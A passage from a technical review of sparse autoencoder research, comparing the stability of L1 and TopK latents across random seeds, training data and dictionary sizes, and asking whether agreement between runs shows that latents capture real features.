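Song and colleagues tuned each design to the setting with the highest agreement, so the designs could differ in L0. That alone doesn't easily explain the reversal, because in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests L1 was more stable than TopK at every k from 32 to 80. Latents that almost never fire are a more plausible cause. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many very rare latents, which lowered the average. Rare latents also agreed less in TopK SAEs, where those that fired up to 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96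 for the most frequent group. The result may be due more to the number of rare latents their L1 recipe produced than to L1 in general.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, 47% of the L1 latents had a close match in the larger run, compared with 29% of the BatchTopK latents. This is weak evidence that L1 SAEs agree more when trained from different random starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same weights. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, with around 1,000 active latents in some of the L1 SAEs and 80 or 160 in the BatchTopK SAEs.

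### Whether agreement shows that latents are right

A method can give consistent results that are wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer on the same data every time, but there is no reason to think those directions are a network's features. SAEs can also make consistent errors. When L0 is too low, latents mix features according to which ones occur together, so two runs on the same data could easily learn the same mixtures. L1's greater stability is therefore compatible with its poor directions on *SynthSAEBench*.

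Disagreement between training runs doesn't prove that latents are wrong, either. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 features. Each SAE matched the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score uses only the 80 latents that best match the features, while the second uses all 160. If those 80 agreed between SAEs at about 0.95, the other 80 would have averaged about 0.59, and most of the disagreement would have come from latents the SAEs didn't need.

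Some features may also be impossible to pin down individually. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run. They also learned latents in the plane, but in different positions each time, so a given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations, unstable latents similarly occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. They fired less often than stable latents, and removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

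Stability shows that an SAE has picked up some real structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated interpretability scores could remain high. So a latent's stability is better evidence that it reflects real structure in the network than a plausible description is. A stable latent might still be a mixture of two features that often occur together.

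Changing the data is a harder test than changing the starting weights, because a mixture depends on which features occur together, while the features themselves should stay the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five datasets for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Between any two datasets, 26% to 59% of the latents matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents also had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

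Peng and colleagues predict this from a theory in which larger SAEs recover the common true features first and then rarer ones, if the sparsity is set appropriately. On that view, much of the disagreement between SAEs comes from rarer features that don't always get a latent. Mixtures could still pass the test if the same features occur together in all five datasets. But comparing L1 and TopK SAEs across datasets in this way, at the same L0, would tell us more about which method finds real features than comparing them across random seeds.
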